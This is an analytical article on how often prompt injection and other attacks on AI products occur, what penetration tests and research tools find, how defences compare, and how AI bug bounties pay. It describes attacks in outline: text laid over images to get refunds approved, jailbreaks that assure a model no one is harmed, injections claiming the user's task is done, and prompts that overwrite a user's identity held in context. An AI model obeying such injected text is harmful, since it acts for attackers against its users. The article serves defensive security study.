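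With 900 ordinary incidents and 100 model-level attacks recorded, model-level attacks are really more common if ordinary incidents are more than 9 times as likely to be detected. In the example they are 12 times as likely to be detected, but other detection probabilities could give a different answer.

| Ordinary incidents detected | Model-level incidents detected | Ratio | True ordinary count | True model-level count |
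|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | 12 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| 60% | 10% | 6 | 1,500 | 1,000 |
| 30% | 5% | 6 | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| 6% | 0.5% | 12 | 15,000 | 20,000 |

Someone who thinks model-level attacks are more common therefore has to show both that companies miss most injections and that they miss ordinary incidents much less often.

Misfiling can lower the ratio needed to reverse the order. Suppose that 100 of the 900 ordinary records began with an injected instruction, as the Cline theft seems to have, and that the person counting classifies attacks by entry point. The counts become 800 and 200, and a ratio of more than 4 to 1 is enough.

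More records would not settle the matter, because most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing the detection probability. If that probability were exactly 5%, chance alone would make the estimate of 2,000 uncertain by about 400 in either direction. If it could be anything from 2% to 20%, the true count could be anything from 500 to 5,000.

A hidden incident also tends to cost less than a recorded one, because people look for the cause of a large loss. If the 100 recorded model-level incidents cost $50,000 each and the 1,900 hidden ones cost $2,000 each, the recorded losses are $5 million and the hidden losses $3.8 million. Counting the hidden incidents then multiplies the number of incidents by twenty but less than doubles the total loss. Quiet thefts of data are an exception, since the victim may never find out what a thief took.

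### The sceptic's reply

Ordinary breaches can go unseen too. A stranger could have copied all of 302.ai's open folder without telling anyone. The thief in the Drift breach used valid tokens, so the requests could have looked like a normal sales tool's. Anyone could have guessed Paradox.ai's "123456" login before two researchers did. If companies in the example detect only 30% of ordinary incidents, those incidents are still the larger group.

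Some ordinary attacks come to light very quickly. Help Net Security reports that a malicious version of LiteLLM, a component that many agents use to reach their models, stayed on a public registry for three hours in March 2026. It was downloaded nearly 47,000 times in those hours. Thousands of strangers can examine a public package, whereas an email to one shop's assistant may have no other reader. So the probability of detecting an ordinary incident varies widely, and 60% is only a guess, probably a good one for poisoned packages and a poor one for copied databases.

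The sceptic can also object that nobody can disprove a claim about unseen incidents. The 100 recorded model-level incidents would imply 10,000 real ones if 1% were detected and 100,000 if 0.1% were, and the records are compatible with either. Companies that warn of hidden attacks often sell the means to find them. OWASP's defence effect is similarly hard to disprove, because its supporters can read a low count as proof of defence but could have read a high one as proof of danger.

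Yet the objection shows only that anyone who estimates the number of unseen attacks must justify the detection probability they assume, not that attacks are rare. Harm also leaves traces, which limit how many unseen attacks there can be. Suppose companies thoroughly investigated 1,000 harmful incidents and established the cause of 950. At most 50 could be unidentified injections, unless the investigators got some of the causes wrong. This limit doesn't apply to thefts that no victim noticed.

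### Evidence that would separate rare from unseen

The four causes predict different results if someone counts the attempts and then searches complete logs for successes.

| Cause | Attempts seen by filters and decoys | Successes found in complete old logs |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | Many | Few |
| Unnoticed | Many | Many that nobody knew about |
| Unreported or misfiled | Many | Many that staff had already dealt with |
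| Not attempted | Few | Few |

A company can also estimate its own detection probability by planting harmless injections in live traffic without warning the staff who watch for attacks. For example, its testers could send emails that tell the assistant to add a meaningless tag to a customer's record. If 40 of these injections work and the staff notice two, the estimate is 5%, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6% to 17%. If the same detection probability applied to the 100 recorded incidents, the true count would be between about 600 and 16,000.

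With 500 working injections and 25 noticed, the range for the true count narrows to about 1,400 to 2,900, so model-level incidents would probably outnumber the 1,500 ordinary ones. Few companies could run that many tests on their own, but a group could pool its results. The group would also need to test how often ordinary attacks are noticed, for example by copying dummy records from a database, because which kind of incident is more common depends on both detection rates. Testers' injections may be easier or harder to notice than a criminal's.

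Comparing two separate searches of the same logs can give an estimate of how many attacks went unseen, without planting any. Ecologists use this method to count animals they cannot see all at once. If a filter finds 60 successful injections, a manual review finds 50, and 10 appear in both, then the manual review caught one in six of the filter's finds. If it caught the same share of all the injections, there were 50 × 6 = 300. The two searches together found 100, so about 200 remain unseen. The estimate is too low if both searches miss the same subtle attacks, which is likely when the filter and the reviewers look for similar wording.

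Another test is to compare the number of injections a company records before and after it starts logging everything its agent reads. If the number jumps while attempts on the company's decoys stay level, the company was missing attacks before. If the number stays near zero, attacks were probably rare there, provided somebody reads the new logs.

Lambros advises companies to spend first where the vote and the records agree, because he treats them as independent evidence. They may be less independent than he suggests, since security practitioners read the same advisories that fill the databases. The areas of agreement, excessive agency and sensitive information disclosure, are still sensible places to start. He points out that limiting what a model can reach is worthwhile whether prompt injection really ranks first or twelfth.

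Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, told ReversingLabs that he accepts the aim of containing damage but fears companies will respond by adding more approval steps. He would rather they learned to detect failures quickly and trace their causes. Tracing a failure to prompt injection requires logs of what the model read. Without them, a product's owner who sees a wrong refund can't tell whether somebody manipulated the model or it made a mistake.

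## What each kind of test finds, and how much of it gets fixed

Unlike incident records, test results don't depend on anyone noticing an attack, because testers know what they tried and write down what worked. But most published results come from companies that sell tests, and these companies choose which figures to put in the headline.

### Cobalt's 32%

In April 2026 Cobalt reported that its testers had rated 32% of their findings in AI and LLM products as high-risk, compared with 12% across all its tests. The figure for AI and LLM products was also 32% the year before. The tests covered more than 2,700 organisations, and the Cyentia Institute analysed the data independently.

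On the web page for its *AI and Pentesting Pulse Report 2026* (2026), Cobalt uses this to claim that AI applications "produce high-risk findings at 2.7x the rate of conventional software". The data don't support that, because 32% is a share of findings, not a number of flaws per product. Suppose testers find 25 flaws in an online shop and rate three of them high-risk (12%), then find six flaws in a chatbot and rate two high-risk (33%). The chatbot has the higher share but fewer high-risk flaws.

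A high share of high-risk findings can also mean that testers recorded few minor flaws. *CyberCX 2026 Hack Report* (2026), an unsigned online summary of another testing company's report, gives figures for tests of internet-facing systems, a common kind of test. Faults in domain settings and outdated encryption make up about 44% of the findings in these tests but under 1% of the severe ones. Routine items like these lower a test's high-risk share, and a tester with two weeks to attack a chatbot may not list them.

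The ratings are also judgements, and a cautious tester may call an attack that rarely works high-risk because of what it could lead to.

### What testers find in AI products

The findings of an "AI test" can include ordinary flaws, and two breakdowns from Cobalt show how much the mix can change. The 2024 figures come from Cobalt's *State of LLM Security Report 2025* (2025), and the later ones from *The AI Pentesting Pulse*, its article on its 2026 data. The last column is apparently the share of each type that testers rated high-risk.

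| Type of finding | Share of findings, 2024 | Share of findings, 2026 data | High-risk, 2026 data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 19.4% | – | – |
| Insecure output handling | 14.5% | 10.2% | 24.4% |
| Prompt injection | 11.5% | 37.6% | 34.4% |
| Stored cross-site scripting | 9.7% | – | – |
| Model denial of service | 5.5% | – | – |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 4.2% | 6.2% | 28% |
| Overreliance on wrong output | 2.4% | – | – |
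| Excessive agency | – | 4% | 37.5% |
| Insecure plugin design and model theft | – | 0.5% | 50% |
| Types not listed | about 33% | about 41% | – |

SQL injection, an ordinary software flaw, was the most common finding in Cobalt's AI tests in 2024. Stored cross-site scripting, in which an attacker saves a script on a page and it runs in other visitors' browsers, is also an ordinary flaw. Together they made up 29% of the findings, so ordinary flaws accounted for at least that share.

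The later breakdown doesn't list the types that make up the remaining 41% of findings, but if its columns describe the same set of findings, the number of high-risk ones among them can be estimated. High-risk prompt injections are 34.4% of 37.6%, or about 13% of all findings, and the other listed types add about 6%. Since 32% of all findings are high-risk, that leaves about 13% for the unlisted types, roughly the same as for prompt injection. Some of these are probably ordinary flaws, since according to the same article, an application with an LLM is still fully exposed to SQL injection.

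Prompt injection's share more than tripled between the two breakdowns. Products may have become easier to manipulate, or testers may have spent more time on manipulation or applied the label more widely. The samples are also small. The smallest total that fits all seven percentages for 2024 is 165 findings, which would mean 32 SQL injections and 19 prompt injections. If that total is right, one or two badly written applications could have put SQL injection at the top.

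The categories also mix different problems. Insecure output handling, which OWASP lists as improper output handling, is close to an ordinary flaw. A web page that displayed a human clerk's text without cleaning it would have the same weakness and need the same fix. Cobalt counts jailbreaks as prompt injection. One of its examples is an AI tutor that testers persuaded to discuss human reproduction with students, which exposed nobody's data. In another, testers got a fraud-detection system to reveal customers' personal information and the layout of its database.

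Another tester's example shows why the product matters more than the label. Kroll's *Uncovering LLM Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a retailer whose AI checks photographs of receipts and pays refunds. Kroll's testers laid text over the image and got the AI to approve a refund that should have gone to a person for review. In 2025 Kroll completed over 100 assessments of products with generative AI. It says it "frequently" found prompt injection but gives no rate.

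### Half of CyberCX's AI tests

CyberCX (2026), an Australian and New Zealand security company owned by Accenture, reported in May that half of its penetration tests of AI applications had produced at least one severe finding. According to the online summary, the rate for web applications was 26%, and "severe" covers critical and high ratings.

CyberCX counted tests and Cobalt counted findings, so a test with twelve severe findings counts once in CyberCX's figure, the same as a test with one. The two results therefore agree less closely than they seem to, although both suggest that testers of AI products often find something serious.

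The uncertainty depends on how many AI tests CyberCX ran. Its announcement covers more than 7,500 engagements over three years, but neither the announcement nor the summary gives the number of AI tests. Web applications and two kinds of network test make up roughly three quarters of the work, and AI tests and 19 other services make up the rest. If CyberCX ran 20 AI tests and half had a severe finding, the 95% confidence interval would run from 27% to 73%, so the true rate could be almost as low as the rate for web applications. With 200 tests and the same proportion, the interval would run from 43% to 57%.

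AI tests rank seventh of the 23 services in the summary. Assessments of Active Directory, the software that manages accounts in many company networks, had a severe finding 78% of the time, internal network tests 71%, and mobile application tests 16%. Some of these differences reflect where the tester starts. An internal network test begins inside the company's outer defences, so a high rate there doesn't mean an outsider could get in more easily.

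The figures also depend on which organisations and products get tested. The blog Shadow AI Watch points out that CyberCX's data cover only organisations that pay for tests, and expects organisations that don't to do worse. But a company with several AI products may pay to test only the riskiest, which would make AI products in general look worse than they are.

Several of the flaws CyberCX found combine an ordinary software flaw with an attack on the model. Some applications kept the user's identity and permissions in the model's context, where the right prompt could overwrite them. The attack works through the model, but the mistake was to put an access check in text that a user can influence. Other flaws, such as bias or profanity, are content failures and would not let anybody steal data.

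None of these headline figures accounts for how many days the testers worked. Someone dividing a budget would want to know how many serious flaws one more day of each kind of testing finds, and that can't be calculated from a share of findings or of tests. The figures are a good reason to test AI products, but they are little help in deciding how to divide the time.

### How much gets fixed

By Cobalt's count, customers had fixed 38.4% of the high-risk findings from AI tests, up from 21% a year earlier. That was the lowest rate for any kind of product, compared with 77.3% for APIs, the interfaces through which programs call one another.

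Gunter Ollman, Cobalt's chief technology officer, says flaws go unfixed because they are inside models made by other companies, which security staff often cannot change. Cobalt's 2025 report also cites pressure to launch quickly, small budgets and a lack of people who know how to make the repairs. Some owners accept the risk.

The 38.4% fix rate includes ordinary flaws, so the rate for model-level flaws is probably lower. If 30% of the high-risk findings were ordinary flaws, and customers fixed those as often as they fix API flaws, they would have fixed only about 22% of the model-level ones. Customers have also had less time to fix a flaw reported last month than one reported in 2022, when Cobalt began testing LLMs. If AI findings are newer on average, that explains part of the gap with APIs.

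The time to fix a high-risk AI finding also rose, from 19 days to 36. Cobalt takes this as a good sign, arguing that in 2025 customers fixed only the easy flaws and have since moved on to ones that require changes to the product's design or help from a supplier. That's plausible, since the share of flaws fixed increased too. But the two figures may not be comparable, because the 2025 report calls the 19 days a mean and the 2026 article calls both figures medians. A few very slow repairs raise a mean much more than a median, so the slowdown could be larger than it looks.

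Fixes are also harder to confirm when an attack works only some of the time. If an injection succeeds on 5% of tries, a tester who retries it ten times has about a 60% chance of seeing no successes even if the developers changed nothing.

### What a run of failures proves

If an attack's success rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent tries all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the largest success rate that is still compatible with *n* failures at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

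1. (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05
2. *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.0
3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table compares it with the exact bound and also gives the chance of finding, in the same number of tries, an attack that works 1% of the time.

| Tries, all failures | Rule of three | Exact upper bound | Chance of seeing a 1% attack at least once |
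|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 25.9% | 10% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% | 26% |
| 100 | 3% | 2.95% | 63% |
| 300 | 1% | 0.99% | 95% |

A tester who makes 100 tries will miss an attack with a 1% success rate more than a third of the time. Any bound she calculates on the success rate also applies only to the attack she tried. Suppose she has 300 tries and 20 tricks that might work on an agent, but only one of them ever works, and it succeeds 30% of the time. If she tries three tricks 100 times each, she has a 15% chance of including the one that works. If she tries all 20 tricks 15 times each, she has a better than 99% chance of finding it.

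An adaptive attacker, who changes each attempt after seeing how the last one failed, also breaks the assumption that the tries are alike, because his hundredth try may be much better than his first. In experiments with *PISmith* (2026), a tool that trains a model to write injections, every fixed attack failed against OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, while the trained attacker reached a success rate of 95%. A tester who ran only the fixed attacks could have applied the rule of three correctly to any number of failures without learning what such an attacker could do.

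### The larger collection that gave a weaker defence

The number of successful attacks can be as misleading as the number of failures. Model developers use automated tools to attack an agent, save the attacks that work and retrain the agent to resist them. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH in Stockholm, tested whether a larger collection of attacks produces a more resistant agent.

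Researchers ran two tools, PISmith and the older RL-Hammer, against small models on 560 practice tasks. Each tool rewards an attacking model whenever its injection works. Against Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, PISmith produced 7,132 working attacks and succeeded on 69% of the tasks, while RL-Hammer produced 4,282 and succeeded on 33%. The researchers retrained Qwen3-4B on each tool's attacks in two ways. Supervised training taught it to copy the actions it would have taken without the injection, and reinforcement learning rewarded it for finishing the user's task without obeying the attacker.

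They then tested the retrained agents on 40 tasks from a different set, using three attacks that were not in the agents' training. One was fixed and imitated the formatting that separates speakers in a conversation. The other two were searches that rewrote the injection up to about 250 times per task. The table gives the number of tasks broken by the most successful of the three. The last column is for PIPETTE, the researchers' own tool.

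| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Llama-8B, supervised | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 | 2 of 40 |

When Qwen3-4B was trained with reinforcement learning, attackers could hijack the resulting agent on 47.5% of the tasks with PISmith's larger collection and 27.5% with RL-Hammer's. PISmith's collection also did worse in both tests on Meta's Llama-8B, but slightly better in the remaining test.

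He and colleagues attribute this partly to repetition. Once a tool finds a trick that works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished, it gets more reward by reusing the trick than by looking for another. Both tools have features meant to encourage variety, but these measure variety in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that their attacker could satisfy such a measure by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text. An agent trained on thousands of versions of one trick learns to resist that trick.

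To check this, the researchers had a model describe how each successful attack redirected the agent. They reduced the descriptions to a list of basic tricks and asked another model how well the list explained attacks from a separate source. On Qwen3-4B the score for RL-Hammer levelled off at about 0.2 out of 1, and PISmith's stopped improving after the first two of nine rounds. PIPETTE gives its attacker an extra reward for tricks not yet on the list, and its score reached about 0.6.

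The evidence for the link is suggestive but weak. Three of the four differences between the two older tools are only one or two tasks out of 40. The fourth, 19 against 11, is larger, but if the two collections were equally good, chance would produce a gap that large a little under one time in ten. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* reports that the team chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already broken them on the unprotected Qwen3-4B, so the percentages overstate how often an attack would work on ordinary tasks. The researchers haven't compared the scoring model's judgements with people's, and they do not claim that repetition is the only cause.

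PIPETTE's collection was the largest, with 8,299 attacks on Qwen3-4B, and gave the strongest defence in all four tests, so the study doesn't show that a large collection is harmful. Because the collection was both larger and more varied than the others, the experiment can't fully separate the effects of size and variety.

*AutoPI* (2026), a second study from the same month, also suggests that the attack tool that succeeds most often doesn't necessarily use the widest variety of techniques. It compares tools against a standard list of 34 injection techniques. At equal cost, a competing tool, CtH, succeeded in 96.9% of cases and used 21 of the techniques, while the version of AutoPI designed for variety succeeded in 73.6% and used 31. Because tools with more successes also tend to cover more techniques, the researchers separately compared the tools at equal numbers of successes.

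New techniques are a better measure of a tester's progress than successes. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good devised an estimate that gives a rough stopping rule. The chance that the next successful attack will use a new technique is about the number of techniques seen exactly once, divided by the number of successes so far. Suppose a tester has 40 successes after the first day, and six techniques have appeared only once. The chance is 6/40, or 15%. After three days she has 120 successes and three such techniques, so the chance falls to 2.5%, and another day of the same work will mostly produce rewordings of known attacks. But the estimate applies only to her current method, and a different tester or an adaptive tool might find something new within an hour.

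### How long a fix lasts

When a developer repairs an ordinary flaw, they can save the tester's request as a regression test, a check that runs automatically on every new version of the software. If the shop fixes the page that showed strangers' orders, the check requests a stranger's order and passes only if the request is refused. One run per version is normally enough, and a later change that brings the flaw back will fail the check. The check won't find the same mistake on a new page that has no check of its own.

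The shop can save successful injections in the same way, but it must run each one about 60 times to have a 95% chance of noticing that the old attack now works 5% of the time. With 50 saved attacks, that means 3,000 runs for every change to the model or its instructions, which a computer can do overnight.

He and colleagues also compared ways of protecting an agent, including filters, isolation and retraining. They ran five fixed attacks, each on 420 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal. These are the results for Qwen3-4B.

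| Protection | Attack success, lowest to highest | Average attack success | User's task finished under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.2% to 46.2% | 33.3% | 44.5% |
| Filter (PromptGuard) | 0% to 31.2% | 10.3% | 25.5% |
| Filter (PIGuard) | 0.7% to 5.7% | 3.3% | 33.8% |
| Isolation (CaMeL) | 1.0% to 2.9% | 1.7% | 37.1% |
| Retraining (PIPETTE) | 0% to 1.4% | 0.5% | 57.9% |

PromptGuard stopped two of the attacks completely and let a third through 31% of the time, so a test with only the first two would have made it look perfect. When it flags a document, it discards the whole document, including the parts the agent needs, which explains why the agent finished so few tasks. CaMeL uses one model to write a plan from the user's request alone and another, which has no tools, to read untrusted text. Its results barely varied between attacks, because the protection depends less on recognising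 an attacker's wording. However, the agent can't easily change its plan in response to what it reads.

Retraining did best in this comparison, but its inventors ran the comparison and used only fixed attacks, which don't adapt to the defense. He and colleagues ran adaptive searches against PIPETTE's retrained agents, but not against the filters or CaMeL. The searches broke between zero and four of the 40 difficult tasks, and even zero successes in 40 tasks is compatible with a true rate of about 7%. An older retraining method, SecOPD, let through 0.5% of the fixed attacks on a larger Qwen model, but one of the adaptive searches broke 12 of the 40 tasks.

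Retraining can also damage the product. In one experiment, supervised training on RL-Hammer's attacks cut Llama-8B's completion rate on ordinary tasks from 40% to 15%, with no attacker present. A company is unlikely to keep a fix like that. PIPETTE's method avoided the loss, but a shop that rents its model usually can't retrain it. The shop also has to repeat its tests when the supplier replaces the model, because a new version can be easier to manipulate than the last.

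Removing a permission lasts longer than adding a filter or retraining because it doesn't depend on the model. If a shop's code refuses any refund above $50, a regression test can request $51 directly, without a prompt, and get the same result whichever model the shop uses. The limit holds until somebody raises it, perhaps to launch a new feature, and then the test will fail. An attacker can still trick the assistant into paying $49, so the shop also needs a limit on the number of refunds.

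Some model-level findings call for this kind of repair. For the fraud-detection system that revealed personal information, Cobalt advised limiting the model's access to the data fields it needed and controlling what it could output. For the AI tutor, it recommended stricter input checks, stronger output filters and better instructions, but a reworded prompt might get around all of these. Developers have a more lasting fix for the applications in which a prompt could change the user's identity, because they can take the identity from the login and check it in code. A tester can then examine that check like any other access control.

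## How testing teams and budgets are divided in practice

Comparing a day spent on ordinary flaws with a day spent on the model would be easier if we knew how many days organisations give to each. The public evidence is indirect because it is in operations, companies and dollars, not hours. Microsoft has published a count of its AI red team's operations, Cobalt has asked companies whether they test their AI products, and the largest AI developers publish rules on what they pay outsiders to find.

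### Microsoft's red team

From 2021 to October 2024, Microsoft's AI red team carried out more than 80 operations on more than 100 products, according to Bullwinkel and colleagues. Apps and features made up 45% of the products, models 24%, plugins 16% and copilots, Microsoft's name for its AI assistants, 15%. So about three quarters of the products connected a model to other software and could have any kind of ordinary software flaw. The rest were models tested on their own, usually through a cloud service, with less surrounding software to examine.

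In 2018, the team looked mainly for traditional software flaws and for ways to make older machine-learning models misread their input. In 2021, most of its work was application security. Since then, it has devoted more and more of its operations to finding harmful output, such as hate speech or instructions for a crime.

Security's share of a team's operations can differ a lot from its share of the team's days. Suppose a team runs 20 operations in a year, 12 on harmful output and eight on security. If each harmful-output operation takes three days and each security operation takes ten, security gets 40% of the operations but 69% of the days.

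Content safety is a third kind of work, and it competes with both kinds of security testing for the same people. In one operation, Microsoft's testers asked a model that reads images for help with illegal activities. It usually refused typed requests but often complied when they laid the same words over a picture. In another, they jailbroke a model by assuring it that no one would be harmed, told it how to persuade people, and connected it to speech software so it could hold a spoken conversation with a scam victim.

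Neither operation exposed anybody's data, but the skills carry over to security testing. Kroll's testers also laid text over an image when they got the retailer's AI to approve a refund. Practice at jailbreaking is much less useful for finding an order page that shows customers other people's orders.

Microsoft's team decides what to test by working back from the harm a product could do to the attacks that could cause it, which lets it skip some tests. A large model may obey instructions written in base64, a way of encoding data as letters and digits, but a small model may not understand them, so Bullwinkel and colleagues consider it a waste of resources to test a small model this way. They also point out that the same model poses far more risk when summarising patient records than when helping with creative writing.

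As the number of products grew, fully manual testing became impractical, and the team built PyRIT, an open-source tool that automates part of the work. The team only finds risks, and the product teams have to fix them, so the testing budget does not pay for repairs.

These figures end in October 2024 and come only from Microsoft, a very large company with its own specialists. They are weak evidence of how a company with a single chatbot divides its testing, or of how Microsoft divides it now that more of its products are agents.

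### Four ways to organise the work

A company can add AI checks to its ordinary application test, set up a separate AI red team, hire outside penetration testers, or pay members of the public for each flaw they report. Large developers use several of these at once.

Schellman, which sells penetration tests, tells companies that already have a quarterly or annual test that they can test their AI at the same time (*Considerations When Including AI Implementations in Penetration Testing*, 2024). One group of testers then sees the whole product and can follow an attack from the prompt to the database.

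The buyer may add the AI part without adding days, so if it takes three days of a ten-day test, only seven remain for the ordinary work. Testers who specialise in websites may also fall back on ready-made attack prompts, which Mindgard expects to fail on most finished products. This arrangement therefore tends to miss prompt injections that testers have to write for the particular product and improve over many attempts.

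A separate red team such as Microsoft's has people who can write those attacks. It can miss ordinary flaws if it concentrates on the model, and Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that testers who ignore databases, input filters and other cloud resources will probably miss important weaknesses. Having two teams can also leave some parts of the product untested. The application testers may consider the refund tool's permissions part of the AI, while the red team considers them part of the application. If neither checks them, the product ships with the flaw that does most to turn a successful injection into a loss.

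Kroll's assessments are outside penetration tests. Outsiders bring skills the owner lacks and are less likely to share the developers' assumptions, which mattered in the IBM tests. But they test the product for a week or two, within a scope agreed beforehand, and the supplier may replace the model a month later.

A bug bounty runs all year and pays outsiders only for valid reports of flaws. OpenAI's security bounty rewarded 409 vulnerabilities between April 2023 and March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. But bounty hunters choose where to look, have little reason to report anything the rules exclude, and cannot reach an assistant that only employees use. A month without reports could mean that the product is sound or that no one tested it.

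None of these arrangements covers AI tools that employees use without approval, often called shadow AI. Help Net Security's *Companies keep bolting AI onto their products* (2026) reports on Cobalt's 2026 survey of 455 security leaders and practitioners, in which shadow AI accounted for 44% of confirmed AI incidents, more than any other cause, including prompt injection. Joe Brinkley, Cobalt's head of offensive security research, says that when an employee pastes company data into such a tool, it shows up in a network scan as normal web browsing. He says companies with mature programmes now monitor traffic to AI services and look for unvetted browser plugins.

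Only about one in five organisations confirmed an incident, so the 44% is probably based on about 40 organisations. An employee's use of a chatbot may also be easier to discover afterwards than an injection. Still, organisations may have to fund shadow AI monitoring from the same security budget as product testing.

### What the bounty rules pay for

OpenAI pays for outside reports through two public bounty programmes. The older one covers ordinary security flaws. In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) added a safety bounty, which pays for attacks in which an attacker's text hijacks another person's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak that person's information. The attack has to work at least half the time.

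That threshold spares OpenAI's staff from investigating flukes, but it also excludes attacks that are useful to criminals. If an injection works on one try in five, a criminal who emails it to 1,000 assistants can expect to hijack 200 of them, but a researcher who reports it doesn't qualify under the rule.

OpenAI's safety bounty pays up to $7,500, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. To earn the maximum, a researcher must report a severe, consistently reproducible problem and recommend clear steps to address it. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from this programme but pays for some of them separately. In 2026, it doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak, one that works across many questions, from $25,000 to $50,000 in its biology programme, which researchers have to apply to join.

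Exceptional reports of ordinary software flaws earn higher rewards than the safety bounty offers. In March 2025 OpenAI raised the maximum reward in its security programme from $20,000 to $100,000. *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the company raised its top reward again in November 2026, to nearly $172,000, about 23 times the safety bounty's maximum.

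Google opened a separate bounty for AI products in October 2025, and it pays for prompt injections that harm another person. OODA Loop's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* reports that Google's examples of qualifying bugs include an indirect injection that makes Google Home unlock a door and an injection that sends the attacker a summary of someone's email. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* describes the exclusions too broadly when it reports that prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues are outside the program's scope.

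Rewards in Google's AI bug bounty depend on the harm and the product. Changing a victim's account or data earns up to $20,000 through a flagship product, such as the Gemini app, and up to $15,000 through a standard product. Extracting sensitive data from either type of product earns up to $15,000. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* reports that bonuses can raise a single reward to $30,000.

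Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* gives three reasons for excluding jailbreaks from the company's bug bounties. They usually affect only the user's own session, so their effect on other people is hard to judge. Google pays the first person to report a flaw, and it is hard to decide whether two jailbreaks are the same. Google also suspects that the number of possible jailbreaks may be unlimited.

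Anthropic completely separates testing for ordinary software flaws from testing for attacks on the model. Its public programme, under rules published in May 2026, covers flaws in infrastructure and code and excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations. The rules do not mention prompt injection. An injection that got Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to run a command without the user's permission would presumably count as a flaw in the permission check. But Anthropic is already working on a broader repair for those checks and warns that it will probably close new reports about them as duplicates.

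Anthropic runs a separate programme for jailbreaks, which researchers must apply to join. The *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a set of harmful questions about biology. Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement and may not publish a jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even after it has stopped working.

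Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* has the most detailed list of rewards, so they can be compared within one product. These are the maximum rewards for a critical flaw in the consumer version of Copilot.

| Type of flaw | Top reward |
|---|---|
| Code injection; unsafe handling of untrusted data (deserialisation) | $30,000 |
| Broken access control; login flaws; SQL injection; server-side request forgery | $20,000 |
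| Information disclosure | $12,000 |
| Cross-site scripting; security misconfiguration | $8,000 |
| Inference manipulation; inferential information disclosure | $8,000 |

Inference manipulation probably covers most prompt injection. Microsoft pays the same for it as for cross-site scripting, and less than half what it pays for broken access control. It does not normally pay for an injection that affects only the attacker, for leaks of the system prompt or for offensive content. Elsewhere, it pays up to $100,000 for cloud flaws and $250,000 for flaws in software on customers' own machines, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft pays security researchers $20M following AI-backed surge in bug reports*.

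Microsoft's list sorts reports by type of flaw, and a submission that fits several types earns the highest single reward. A prompt injection that ends with the attacker's code running on a Microsoft server might earn $30,000 as code injection instead of $8,000 as inference manipulation. A comparison based on these payments would then count it as an ordinary software flaw. The Cline theft was counted the same way in OSV's database.

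| Company | Attacks on the model that can earn a reward | Attacks on the model that normally don't | Top reward for an attack on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Injections that hijack another person's agent; universal biology jailbreaks | Other jailbreaks | $7,500, or $50,000 for biology |
| Google | Injections that harm another person | Jailbreaks and other content problems | $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses |
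| Microsoft (Copilot) | Injections that affect another user | Injections that affect only the attacker; system prompt leaks | $8,000 as inference manipulation |
| Anthropic | Universal biology jailbreaks | Other jailbreaks | $35,000 |

These companies pay less for injections, but not necessarily because they consider them less dangerous. A reward also depends on how rare the flaw is and how useful the report will be. A developer can fix broken access control once it is reported, but a report of a new injection may add only another wording for a weakness the company already knows about. Microsoft, for instance, usually doesn't pay for reports of a type of flaw if it is already looking for a broad way to mitigate it.

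A higher reward does not necessarily attract more hunters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hunter who spends a month looking for code injections has a 2% chance of earning $30,000, while a month spent trying to manipulate the model's inference gives her a 10% chance of earning $8,000. She would earn $600 on average from the first and $800 from the second, so she will choose to attack the model.

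The exclusions also leave work for companies that build on these products. Microsoft would not normally pay for flaws in a badly designed agent that a user had created, under a bounty for its workplace assistant that was open only to participants in a hacking event in early 2026. Anthropic's rules make users responsible if they let Claude Code edit files without asking and another program then runs those files. A shop that builds its assistant on a rented model should therefore not expect the supplier's bounty hunters to find flaws in the shop's design.

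### Payments, reports and surveys

Google's bounty payments come closest to showing how money is divided. SecurityWeek reports that researchers earned more than $430,000 for flaws in Google's AI products between 2023 and October 2025, and that Google paid $12 million across all its bounties in 2024. Even if Google had paid all $430,000 in 2024, it would have been less than 4% of that year's total.

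Rewards to outsiders for AI flaws were a small part of Google's bounty spending, but that share does not measure how much of Google's risk comes from AI. Google's other products are older and more numerous, and the company does not pay for jailbreaks. Some of the $430,000 may also have gone to people who found ordinary flaws in AI products.

HackerOne runs bug bounties for other companies. In *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (Zorz, 2026), its chief executive, Kara Sprague, says that the number of programmes that include AI products has doubled in two years and that valid reports of AI vulnerabilities have risen 222%. If both figures cover the same period, reports per programme rose by about 60%. Some of these reports may describe ordinary software flaws in AI products rather than attacks on the model.

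Cobalt's 2025 survey found that 66% of organisations regularly tested their generative AI products. A company that runs a one-day scan every quarter could count the same as one with a permanent red team. Cobalt also reports that only 33% of education organisations test regularly. Its other figures for education are 67% and 100%, and three respondents would be enough to produce all of these percentages, so the 33% may mean very little.

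### What decides the division besides risk

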